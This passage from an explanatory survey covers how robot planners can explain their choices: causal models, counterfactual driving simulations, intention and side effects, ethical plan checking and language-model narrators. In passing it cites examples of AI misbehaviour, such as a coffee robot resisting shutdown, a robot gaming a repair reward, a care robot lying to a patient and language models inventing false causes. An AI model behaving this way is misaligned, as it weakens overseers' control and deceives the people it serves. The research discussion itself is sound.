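The second phrase doesn't quite match the number behind it. The robot's planner combines distance and crowd density in a single cost, so the 6,729 points reflect both. The direction of the comparison is right, because a longer route can have a lower combined cost only if it is less crowded. But to say how much less crowded, the robot would need to keep the two parts of the cost separate, as in reward decomposition.

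If the two plans score the same on both objectives, the robot says it "decided to go this way because" its route is just as short and equally crowded. This is not a reason for the choice, and neither was the shopping robot's tie between the glasses and the watch.

Korpan and Epstein ran Why-Plan while a simulated robot drove to 40 destinations in a large office. Why-Plan produced 3,327 explanations in an average of 4.9 milliseconds each, fast enough to answer someone on the spot. They had not yet tested the explanations on people. Why-Plan also assumes that the person and the robot know the same facts and differ only in their objectives. If the person asks because she knows that the corridor ahead is closed, the robot will talk about crowds instead of the closure.

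### Was it the situation, the rewards or the odds?

A robot that keeps well away from people may place a high cost on collisions, or it may overestimate how likely they are. Its expected cost for a collision combines the two, so even a decomposed score can't show which one made the difference. Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, separate them with a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. Their model describes the calculation by which a planner solves an MDP. Its central equation gives the value of a state:

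V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The shopping robot's planner repeats this step in value iteration, with a discount factor γ added. T gives the transition probabilities, and R gives the immediate reward.

To find out what caused an action, the method changes some variables, works through the equations again and checks whether the action changes. It also accounts for variables that make a difference only if others change too. It gives each cause a responsibility score between 0 and 1. If no other variable has to change, the score is the share of the cause's possible values that would have led to a different action.

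In the main example, a robot on a grid can turn left or right. If it turns left, it has a 60% chance of reaching a goal worth −50 and a 40% chance of reaching one worth 80. If it turns right, it has a 99% chance of reaching a goal worth −40 and a 1% chance of reaching one worth 100. Leaving aside small costs along the way, turning left is worth 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 2 on average, and turning right is worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 40 = −38.6, so the robot turns left.

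The answer to "why left?" depends on which variables the engineers treat as possible causes. Among the rewards, the method finds the −40 on the right (score 0.55) and the 80 on the left (0.30). Among the transition probabilities, it finds the 1% chance on the right (0.66) and the 60% chance on the left (0.56). When the engineers ask about the robot's situation in another scenario, the highest-scoring cause is that the robot will soon break down, since it would not have reached a nearby goal in time. All of these answers are correct, but they are useful to different people, since the person who sets the rewards can't make a floor less slippery.

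The method can also expose a bad objective. In one scenario, the researchers gave the robot a small reward for repairing itself. The reward of 80 was then no longer a cause of its turning left, because the robot was now going left to repair itself over and over.

Nashed and colleagues keep the discount factor fixed, so their method never identifies it as a cause. A robot that discounts the future heavily may pass up a large reward because it is far in the future. The method would then attribute the choice to the rewards or the probabilities, and the owner might change those instead of the discount factor. The method is also exact only for planning over a limited number of steps, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. It describes a planner that solves the model's equations, but a planner that samples only some of the possible futures may act on a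 value that differs from the one in the model.

In a user study, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations for each. Four came from the causal method, and three came from older methods that use rules of thumb to pick out important factors. People preferred the causal explanations to older ones that cited the same kind of factor. When the car moved to the right lane, an older method's explanation was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was 2 seconds from a collision there and that the right lane was empty.

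The participants also preferred explanations that cited the situation to ones that cited rewards or probabilities. That preference makes sense for ordinary driving, but robots sometimes need to mention their rewards, because an owner can't discover a faulty repair reward from explanations that cite only the robot's location.

### Simulating other futures on the road

In traffic, much of the uncertainty comes from what other drivers will do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating what else could have happened. CEMA needs a program that can predict how the traffic will develop, and the car's own planner can do this.

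Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 futures, in which the other vehicles may have different destinations. The car changes lanes in only some of these futures. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the average reward with and without it, separately for travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination. If the car arrives in 20 seconds on average when it changes lanes and in 27 when it doesn't, and the other differences are small, CEMA reports that changing lanes decreases the time to the goal.

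To find the mechanism, CEMA trains a simple statistical model to predict from the other vehicles' behavior whether the car will change lanes. The features that best predict this count as the main causes. In the published example, another vehicle had cut in front of the car and begun to slow down. When the passenger asks why changing lanes is faster, CEMA's answer is that this vehicle is slower than the car and is decelerating. The passenger gets both a purposive and a causal explanation from the same set of simulations.

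If the car's own planner drives the simulated car, the comparison shows how that planner responds to different traffic. With a cruder model, CEMA would explain that model's behavior instead of the planner's. Even with the car's own planner, an average difference shows the effects of the lane change, some of which may be side effects rather than aims.

CEMA also leaves the odds out of its answers. In another published example, the car enters a junction without stopping. CEMA explains that stopping would have taken longer, and when the passenger asks about the danger, it says that a collision "would not have occurred" because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. But a hundred simulations are too few to rule out a collision. Even if none of them ended in one, the true risk could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean a crash about once every 33 junctions.

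Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios, where its answers agreed with explanations by the developers of the car's planner. It still found the main causes with 20 vehicles in a scenario. They also asked 54 people to explain the car's behavior in their own words, and had 200 others rate the best of these explanations alongside CEMA's on a five-point scale. When the raters didn't know which explanations came from CEMA, they rated the human ones 0.22 points lower on average. These ratings show that CEMA's explanations are convincing, but they can't show whether the explanations are faithful, because the raters saw only animations of the traffic and couldn't check what the planner had weighed.

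In a follow-up system called AXIS, a language model chooses what to simulate (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). It can query the simulator about what would have happened if a car had turned, for instance, or had not been there. After several rounds, it writes an explanation based on the results. Across ten scenarios and five language models, access to the simulator raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7%. Another language model judged correctness, so this result doesn't show how people would rate the explanations.

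In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a doctoral project presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Montese (2026) argues that explanations of driving should identify causes, follow the rules of good conversation and refer to purposes. The method uses recordings of a car's driving and an analyst's list of desires the car might have, such as avoiding collisions or letting pedestrians cross. It then estimates the probability that the car will fulfill each desire from its current state. Montese calls this probability the car's intention.

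A high probability on this measure may only mean that the desire is easy to fulfill. Montese therefore compares it with the highest probability the car could reach by doing everything possible towards that desire. A car with a 40% chance of letting a pedestrian cross is doing all it can if 40% is the highest it could reach. If it could reach 90%, it is either driving badly or giving priority to something else.

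Montese wants such a car to be able to say that it prioritized safety over changing lanes. But the method infers priorities from the car's behavior without examining what the planner weighed, so this explanation would be a post hoc narrative even if it fitted every recorded drive. The work on priorities is in progress and has no test results yet.

### When a sound choice turns out badly

Suppose the crowding score of −1 for route A is an average. Nine times out of ten the corridor is empty and the score is 0, but one time in ten a lecture has just ended and the score is −10. The robot takes route A, meets the crowd and gets a total of −16, whereas route B would have given it −9. If someone asks why it went that way, it can't truthfully say that route A was less crowded. It also shouldn't say that it made a mistake, because it would be right to choose route A again with the same information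 and objectives.

A faithful answer would state the forecast and the outcome separately, as in "I expected this corridor to be empty nine times out of ten, and today it wasn't." The robot can give this answer only if it has a record of the probabilities it used when it chose.

Even an explanation based on the most likely outcome can make a sound choice look bad. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the path a robot will most likely follow under its own policy with the most likely path under the foil. For the robot on the grid, the most likely path on the left ends at −50 and the one on the right at −40, so this comparison would suggest turning right. The robot turned left because of the 40% chance of reaching 80, which the most likely path leaves out. Nashed and colleagues' method does identify that less likely goal as the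 main contributor to the decision.

"I was unlucky" is also a convenient excuse, and checking whether it is true takes a record of many trips, not just one bad one. If the robot keeps forecasting a 10% chance of a crowd but encounters a crowd half the time, its forecasts are wrong and its owner should correct them. If the forecasts are accurate but the owner still dislikes the results, the weights need to change.

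After a failure, people often want to know what went wrong as well as why the robot chose as it did. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews methods for explaining failures. It reports a study in which people without technical training were best at identifying a failure and its solution when the explanation described the context and the robot's earlier actions. It also discusses robots that use an internal simulator to investigate surprises. In one example, a robot carrying an object behind someone hits a pothole it hadn't seen, and the object falls. The robot could simulate the event with potholes of different sizes and positions until the simulated sensor readings match the real ones. It could then explain that the pothole caused the fall, but this wouldn't explain why it chose that path.

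Marfil and colleagues found far fewer methods for explaining plans that a robot did not carry out than for explaining what it did. Only three of the nine approaches they tabulate can explain such alternatives. Their review appeared in 2026, but its count of publications stops in January 2024, so it provides little information about more recent work.

### What an average leaves out

Sukkerd and colleagues' robot can report that "the expected number of collisions is 0.8". That could mean an 80% chance of one collision or an 8% chance of ten. If the planner's cost is proportional to the number of collisions, it treats these two risks as equally bad, and the average is an accurate summary of what it weighed. But many people would not consider them equally bad, so they need to know that the robot does.

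An average also doesn't show when things will happen. A person waiting for a delivery might accept a robot that starts slowly but not one that stops for several minutes outside the door, even if the expected delay is the same. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, therefore explain an action by the sequence of outcomes the agent expects from it. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* also splits the expected reward by time, so that an agent can report when it expects a reward, how large it expects the reward to be and how confident it is of getting it.

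A robot can't fit all of this into one sentence, and few listeners would want it to. For the two corridors, "I went this way because it is usually less crowded" is a fair first answer, since "usually" shows that the robot was relying on odds. But the answer leaves out the exchange rate, which every planner without strict priorities has. The robot could state it by adding that it would have gone through the crowd if the quieter route had added more than 4 points of time instead of 2.

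## Which results did the robot aim at, and which were side effects?

Suppose a hospital robot takes a short corridor at night to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It delivers the medicine and wakes a patient as it passes his room. The robot caused both results, and its planner may have predicted both, but a purposive explanation should mention only the results the robot was aiming for. A nurse would let the robot carry on if it said "I took the corridor to deliver the medicine", but would switch it off if it said "I took the corridor to wake the patient".

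### Links between the steps of a plan

One way to identify an action's purpose is to look at what it made possible later in the plan. The robot that picked up a blue block to get at the orange one explained itself this way. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, examine the usual tool for this, the *causal link*. A causal link (A, e, B) means that action A makes fact e true, B (a later action or the goal) needs e, and nothing in between undoes e. Several explanation programs turn each link into a sentence of the form "I did A to achieve e, which enables B."

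Lindner and Olz show how this goes wrong with a robot that must serve a coke and keep the fridge stocked. The fridge holds one can, and the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the coke empties the fridge, which creates a causal link from serving to refilling. The robot therefore says that it served the coke in order to refill the fridge. Similarly, a hospital robot that calls a nurse whenever it wakes someone might say that it woke the patient so that it could call a nurse.

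Some causal links that an explanation needs are missing. For example, if a robot passes too close to someone and then apologizes, no causal link connects the two actions, because the robot can apologize at any time. Joining links into chains can also produce misleading explanations. Serving the coke leads to refilling the fridge, and refilling leads to a full fridge, so a program that skips the middle step will report that serving coke results in coke being in the fridge.

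Lindner and Olz therefore separate facts that make a later action necessary from facts that only make it possible. A fact is a *demander* of an action if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached its goal with some or all of the remaining steps. The empty fridge is a demander of refilling, because a full fridge would not have needed it. The robot can then say that serving the coke emptied the fridge, which *required* refilling it. The close pass is likewise a demander of the apology, because without it the robot would have had nothing to apologize for. A precondition that is not a demander is an *enabler*.

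The same action can have different explanations depending on the goal. A robot might carry a chair from an office to the hallway because someone wants a chair in the hallway. In that case, the chair being in the office only makes the move possible. If the goal is instead to get the chair out of the office, the chair being there makes the move necessary.

In a demonstration, a robot asked people to open and close a laboratory door for it and explained each step. Computing the links and sentences for this three-step plan took 120 milliseconds, but the problem is NP-complete, so the time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The method also doesn't solve the problem with chains or handle results that have two sources. If a robot serves coffee and water, both actions achieve the goal of serving a drink, and the links can't show which action was meant to achieve it. Lindner and Olz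 suggest that the robot could say only that both actions had this result, though they suspect that such neutral language makes a robot seem less like a competent agent.

### What if the result were guaranteed?

The hospital robot chose its route by weighing costs, which causal links don't represent. Suppose its planner scored three options:

| Option | Medicine delivered | Patient woken | Time | Total |
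|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | +10 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| Quiet route | +10 | 0 | −4 | 6 |
| Stay in the pharmacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that result. Suppose the medicine would reach the ward whatever the robot did. Staying in the pharmacy would then score 10, so the robot would stay. This means it took the corridor in order to deliver the medicine. Now suppose the patient would wake up whatever the robot did. The corridor would still score 7, against 4 for the quiet route and −2 for staying, so the robot would still take the corridor. Waking the patient was therefore a side effect.

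The formal definition uses a structural causal model, in which engineers can fix some variables and recalculate the rest. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a, which here is its total score. The agent intends to *affect* the variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O satisfies

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′; O′ := O′ₐ), taken over all a′ in REF(a),

and no smaller part of O′ does. O′ₐ stands for the values that the variables in O′ would have had under a, and REF(a) is the *reference set*, the alternatives with which a is compared. In words, if the agent could have the same results in O′ without doing a, some alternative would be at least as good as a, and every variable in O′ is needed to make this so.

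The definition uses a set of results, O′, because an action can have several reasons. Suppose the robot also carries mail worth 8 points, which raises the corridor's total to 15. Staying would score 10 if only the medicine were guaranteed and 8 if only the mail were. The robot would still go in both cases, so testing one result at a time would suggest that it aimed at neither. Guaranteeing both raises the score for staying to 18, more than the corridor's 15, which shows that the robot aimed at both. The set excludes the patient's waking because the inequality holds without it.

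The answer also depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which the action is compared. If the only alternative is staying in the pharmacy, the robot took the corridor to deliver the medicine. If the only alternative is the quiet route, guaranteeing delivery changes nothing, but giving the quiet route the corridor's travel time would raise its score to 9, so the robot took the corridor to save time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this freedom to choose the reference set may seem to allow ad hoc choices. When a robot is answering a question, though, the foil, or the alternative the questioner has in mind, can settle the choice. For "Why did you go out at all?" the alternative is staying in the pharmacy, and for "Why didn't you take the quiet route?" it is the quiet route.

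A second definition identifies which result the agent intends. The agent intends to *bring about* O = o if it intends to affect O, o is a possible result of the action, and no other possible result o* is better, so that EU(O := o) ≥ EU(O := o*). A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies in surgery, the surgeon did not intend to bring about the death, because survival was also possible and would have been better.

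### Results that the agent could not influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this second definition. In their example, a program recommends videos and scores points when the user watches. It scores highest when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which no recommendation can cause. By the 2018 definition, the program intends the watching only when the user falls asleep. When the user watches because of its recommendation, the program does not intend that result, because it isn't the best possible one.

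To correct this, Ward and colleagues relate intention to *settings*. A setting fixes everything that chance decides, such as whether the user falls asleep. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes O in setting e if there is an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y := Y_π in the settings W).

Y is a set of variables that includes O, and Y_π stands for their values under π. For each variable, W gives the settings in which it is fixed, and for variables in O these must include e. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary. In words, the agent acted for a result if another policy would have been at least as good had that result been guaranteed on the relevant occasions.

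Suppose a nurse sometimes fetches the medicine herself. The robot intentionally causes the delivery only on the nights when she doesn't, because on the other nights the medicine would reach the ward without the robot. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

A simpler test sets the value of a result to zero instead of guaranteeing the result. The shopping robot's owner used a version of it when she said "Suppose you didn't have to." The hospital robot would stay in the pharmacy if delivery had no value, but it would still take the corridor if waking the patient didn't matter. The two tests agree in these cases, but they can disagree about means. Getting through the ward door has no value of its own, so setting its value to zero changes nothing. Guaranteeing it does change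 the plan, because a robot already inside the ward wouldn't drive there.

Therefore, only the guarantee test finds the intermediate steps that the robot aimed at. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. It gets beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends all three, because it would skip any of them if the result were guaranteed anyway. An explanation that listed only the final goal would leave out the resistance to being switched off, which is probably what its owner most needs to know.

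### Waking someone on purpose

Suppose that on another night the ward door is locked and only the patient can reach the button that opens it. The robot sounds a chime, and the patient wakes up and lets it in. If he had already been awake, he would have opened the door without the chime. The robot therefore woke him on purpose, even though its planner penalizes waking him.

In both cases the medicine arrives and the patient loses sleep. Both break a norm against making noise at night, but only the chime breaks a norm against waking patients to get a job done. A robot therefore needs to know what it was aiming at, as well as what happened, to say which norms it broke.

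"I didn't mean to wake him" would be true of the robot in the corridor, which predicted that the patient would wake and accepted it for 2 points, but also of a robot whose planner has no information about patients. Ward and colleagues mention that the law has a notion of *indirect intent*, which extends to side effects that were almost certain. To answer faithfully, the robot should therefore also say whether its planner predicted the waking. Engineers responding to the nurse's complaint would then change a weight in the first robot and add an objective to the second.

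The result of the test depends on which variables engineers include in the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, that person intends the death as well.

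The chime example has the same weakness. If, in the robot's model, the chime opens the door directly and the patient's waking is a separate effect, then guaranteeing that he wakes doesn't open the door, so the test classifies his waking as a side effect. The robot would be reporting its planner's reasoning correctly if it called his waking a side effect, but the planner's model of the ward would be wrong.

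### Checking a plan against ethical principles

The best-known principle that treats means and side effects differently is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a harm may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good even where it would be wrong as a means to the same good. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) cites an experiment in which many people judged a series of moral dilemmas, and their choices followed the doctrine whatever their ethical views. This is one reason to think people will expect robots to distinguish means from side effects.

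Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, check whole plans against this and other principles. A modeler first gives every action and every fact a moral value, which is negative if it is bad. By their version of double effect, a plan is permissible under five conditions:

- Its actions are good or neutral in themselves.
- The agent intends something good.
- The agent intends nothing bad.
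- Nothing bad is a means to the goal.
- The good sufficiently outweighs the bad.

The program makes this check by working out what would have happened otherwise. To see whether an action caused a harm, it replaces the action with doing nothing and traces the plan again, skipping any later step that has become impossible. To see whether the harm was a means, it can delete only the harmful effect and see whether the plan still reaches its goal. If the chime no longer wakes the patient, the door stays shut, so his waking was a means. But the medicine still arrives if the drive down the corridor no longer wakes him, so in that case his waking was a side effect.

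The next table applies four of the principles to the two nights. Delivery has a moral value of 10, waking the patient has a value of −2, and everything else is neutral.

| Principle | Takes the corridor although a quiet route exists | Sounds the chime because there is no other way in |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no action is bad in itself | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarianism: no reachable outcome is better | Impermissible | Permissible |
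| Do no harm: the plan causes nothing bad | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible |

The doctrine of double effect permits the robot to use the corridor even though it could have delivered the medicine without waking anyone. The fifth condition weighs a plan's good results against its bad ones, but doesn't compare the plan with its alternatives. A hospital that wanted its robots to avoid needless disturbance would have to add a rule requiring this.

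*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes an earlier system. In one of its cases, a care robot gets Mr. Smith to exercise by telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The lie gives him a false belief, the belief motivates him to exercise, and the exercise keeps him healthy. Utilitarianism permits the lie because the benefit to his health outweighs the harm of the false belief, but the principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is a means to his health.

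In another case, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. The doctrine of double effect permits this because, in the model, the others survive when the boat stays afloat, and the death does not help save them. Many people would find this reasoning too convenient. Philosophers discuss such cases as the problem of closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the criticisms of double effect.

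In the 2017 system, the modeler also writes down what each action is intended to achieve. When the robot cites an intention, it repeats the modeler's description, which may not match a planner's goals. The 2019 method avoids this by taking intentions from the planner's goals.

### From a verdict to an explanation

A program can also work out why a plan passed or failed. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) write each principle as a logical formula and look for the smallest sets of facts that settle whether it is true. Suppose the hospital robot's route wakes two patients and the principle is to do no harm. Each waking is a *sufficient reason* for the verdict, because it alone would make the plan impermissible. The *necessary reason* consists of both wakings, because the robot has to avoid both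 to make the plan permissible. If the robot mentioned only the patient in room 4, the nurse might think that avoiding room 4 would be enough.

For contrastive questions, the user names a foil and a principle, and the system plans again with both as constraints. If no plan satisfies both, it drops the principle, finds a plan that contains the foil and explains why that plan is impermissible. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version in which a robot can either lie to an old man called Frank or beg him to exercise. The explanation is that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and the plan to beg is permissible because begging him is not bad.

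A plan can be permissible under double effect without that being the robot's reason for choosing it. The trip down the corridor is permissible, but the robot took that route because it was faster. If it said "I went that way because waking him would only be a side effect", it would be citing a principle its planner never used. That explanation would be faithful if the planner had rejected every plan that failed the double-effect check. The 2022 system can make a planner enforce such a check for deontology, utilitarianism and do-no-harm, but not yet for double effect.

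Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analyzed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished implausibly fast or slowly. Each person read a robot's verdict on the ordinary trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five. The robot explained its verdict using one of the three principles, and some explanations also discussed the alternative. The participants then predicted the robot's verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

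The most informative comparison is between two groups whose only verdict was that pulling the lever was permissible, but who read different reasons for it. One group read that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and the other that saving five lives is better than saving one. The first group thought it much less likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man, a difference that must come from the reasons.

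Discussing the alternative had no statistically significant advantage. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out the contrast themselves. They did not test double effect, and they expect that a principle with several conditions may need an explanation of its own. The robot in the study was judging what a man should do, so the results don't show how well people understand a robot that explains its own actions.

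### When the purpose is the designer's

A robot can report its own objective accurately and still leave out why someone wanted it to behave that way. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, describe a robot that has to reach a flag in as few moves as possible. Its designer wants it to pass some ads on the way, so they start it facing left and place boxes that make another passage too narrow. The robot truthfully explains that it is too wide to fit through that passage and that its route is one of the shortest, but it doesn't mention the ads.

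Passing the ads is a side effect for the robot, because it would take the same route if the ads weren't there. By the same test, the designer aimed at this result, because they would have had no reason to place the boxes if the robot had been going to pass the ads anyway.

Caglar and colleagues add a *designer explanation* to the robot's own explanation. It first gives the user enough information to see that every optimal plan meets the designer's goal. It then identifies something the designer controlled, such as the boxes, that would have allowed an optimal plan to miss this goal if it had been different.

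Designers may prefer to keep their goals hidden, so Caglar and colleagues expect an outside party to run the program, and that party has to guess the designer's goal. In their speed tests, they picked the "designer's goals" at random from the results of the robot's plans, and the program still produced explanations. A designer explanation can therefore show that the design served a certain goal, but not that anyone had that goal. Designer explanations also took between 8 and 76 seconds on average for each problem, while ordinary explanations of the same plans took less than half a second.

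In a study, 120 people guided robots through six such scenes and could accept the recommended route or choose another. One group got no explanations, a second got the robot's, and a third got both the robot's and the designer's. In the scenes with two routes, people who read only the robot's explanation chose the route without ads 55.8% of the time. Those who also read the designer's explanation chose it 18.3% of the time and reported more trust in the designer.

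Caglar and colleagues had expected people to avoid the ads to save time, but each ad took only a few seconds. Some participants thought they were supposed to help the designer, and one wrote that avoiding the ads might mean "failing the brief". Many evidently understood the designer's purpose but had little reason in the study to resist it.

### Does a planner have purposes at all?

Ward and colleagues report that many researchers avoid saying that an AI system intends anything, and that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against words such as "believes" and "intends". One objection is that the guarantee test is too easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating off when sunshine warms the room, so by this test it was heating the room in order to make it warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems would pass the version of their definition that uses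 only behavior, in which an observer guarantees a result and watches whether the agent does something else.

Observing behavior can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The refusal may not mean that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, as the test implies if taken literally. Besides saying that he had nothing to learn, the added sentence named the explosive in English, which may have made the model recognize what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

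The test can also show that a system lacks the purpose its designers intended. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it kept running to the right. The intended goal of getting the coin was therefore not enough to explain its behavior. If attributing purposes were only a way to flatter machines, we would expect to describe the program as trying to get the coin.

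A planner is also easier to test than GPT-4, because engineers can guarantee one result in its model and rerun it with everything else unchanged. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test agrees with the one based on the agent's own model if the agent always chooses optimally, however the situation changes, and never departs from an equally good alternative. A planner that searches only some of its options may not meet these conditions. It might still drive to the ward after engineers have guaranteed the delivery, because it never considered staying where it was.

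For a planner that compares its options, "I took the corridor to deliver the medicine" is a claim about a calculation, and it can be false. It doesn't imply that the robot understands what medicine is for or that anyone should blame it for waking the patient. Saying that a thermostat has a purpose doesn't imply understanding or blame either, but a thermostat has no alternatives to compare. The hospital robot's planner can also report that the robot would have stayed in the pharmacy if the medicine would have arrived without it.

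## Can a language model say why the robot acted?

Engineers can check the hospital robot's explanation, "I took the corridor to deliver the medicine," by rerunning its planner's calculation. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, can write the same sentence without any such calculation. It learned from text full of people giving reasons, so it can produce a plausible one for almost anything a robot does.

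How a language model can faithfully explain a robot's action depends on whether the model chose that action. In some robots, a separate planner decides and the language model only describes the decision. The model then has to receive the planner's reasons and report them without adding any. In other robots, the model chooses the action itself, often after writing out its reasoning. That reasoning is a faithful explanation only if it helped determine the action.

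### What the narrator has to work with

A language model given only a log of the hospital robot's positions and movements can describe the trips accurately, but it has to guess the reasons for them because the log doesn't contain the planner's scores. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong such guesses can be. They simulated a rescue mission on a grid, with an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that treats the victims under it. One strategy had the two agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and another had them explore the rooms first. The researchers had programmed the strategies, so they knew the right explanation for every move.

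The hardest moves to explain were those that fit both strategies. When the agents were exploring, GPT-4 named the right strategy in none of 20 such cases, even when given a sample of the agents' states and actions. Its answers reflected an assumption that agents on a rescue mission would be rescuing. This inflated its accuracy when they were rescuing, which was 60% with the sample and 70% without any data on their behavior.

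GPT-4's score for the exploring agents rose to 90% when it received a *decision path* instead. To produce one, the researchers trained a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests, to imitate the agents. The decision path is the series of tests that leads to the action in question. For an exploring agent, most of these tests check whether rooms are still unexplored, so GPT-4 has little basis for explaining the action as a rescue. GPT-4 still named the agent's specific goal in only 35% of these cases.

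A decision path comes from a tree, a second program that copies the planner, so it is not the planner's own record. If the explored rooms always happen to be the ones with the lights on, the tree might test for lights while the agent tests for exploration, and both would make the same moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. That may be true for predicting an agent's next move, but an engineer who wants to correct the agent needs to know which test it used.

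### One explainer for each part of the robot

Records from inside the robot avoid the problem of the copy, but a robot produces many of them. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting answers from them. Their robot, a TIAGo home assistant, had five components: a task planner, navigation, speech, asking people for help, and recommending pizzas. HEXAR gives each component its own explainer. For navigation, a language model reads the relevant logs. For requests for help, HEXAR adapts the causal method that gave the caregiver an exact frustration threshold, and a language model rewords the result. The speech explainer uses a prepared sentence for the one fault it can report, running out of time.

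When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether the last plan was invalid or any of its steps failed. If so, it sends the question to the explainer for the component involved. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

Love and colleagues staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person who refuses to help. They used three versions of the task and three questions for each situation, which made 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a system that ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge their answers. Three of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer counted as accurate if it named the real cause and included nothing false.

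| | Named the real cause | Included something false | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

The merged answers usually contained the real cause, but often alongside an invented one. In one case, the robot had not brought coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. HEXAR and the merged answer both gave this reason, but the merged answer also included the false claim that the robot had planned the trip wrongly.

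HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. Its one mistake came when someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" after the planner had left out that trip. The selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. That reply didn't mislead anyone, but the selector's rule could cause worse mistakes, because after a navigation failure it would also send the navigation explainer a question about pizza.

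These scores don't show whether HEXAR can explain why a planner made a particular plan. The researchers inserted faulty plans by hand to create planning errors reliably. An explainer could correctly say that the plan lacked a step, but not why, since the robot's planner hadn't made the plan. In two other situations, the robot broke a social norm by approaching someone badly. The causes were poor navigation and an unsteady estimate of the person's position, so an explanation based on manners would have been wrong. None of the 20 situations required the robot to rank one objective above another. To explain such a choice, HEXAR would need a planner that recorded its ranking.

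### Reasons for refusing

When a robot refuses a request, it can often give a short reason that people can check. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) makes the reason explicit by separating the decision to refuse from the planning. A language model compares each instruction with a map of the home and scores, from 0 to 1, how ambiguous the instruction is, how far it mentions things that don't exist, and how far it contradicts the map. Under a fixed rule, the robot refuses if the score for missing things exceeds 0.80 or the score for contradictions exceeds 0.85, and asks for clarification if the score for ambiguity exceeds 0.40. If no score exceeds its limit, the decision depends on their weighted sum.

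The rule also refuses when the sum exceeds 0.70, but with the published weights, the sum can't exceed 0.695 unless one of the scores has crossed its own limit. So every refusal at this stage has a specific reason, either that something is missing or that something contradicts the map.

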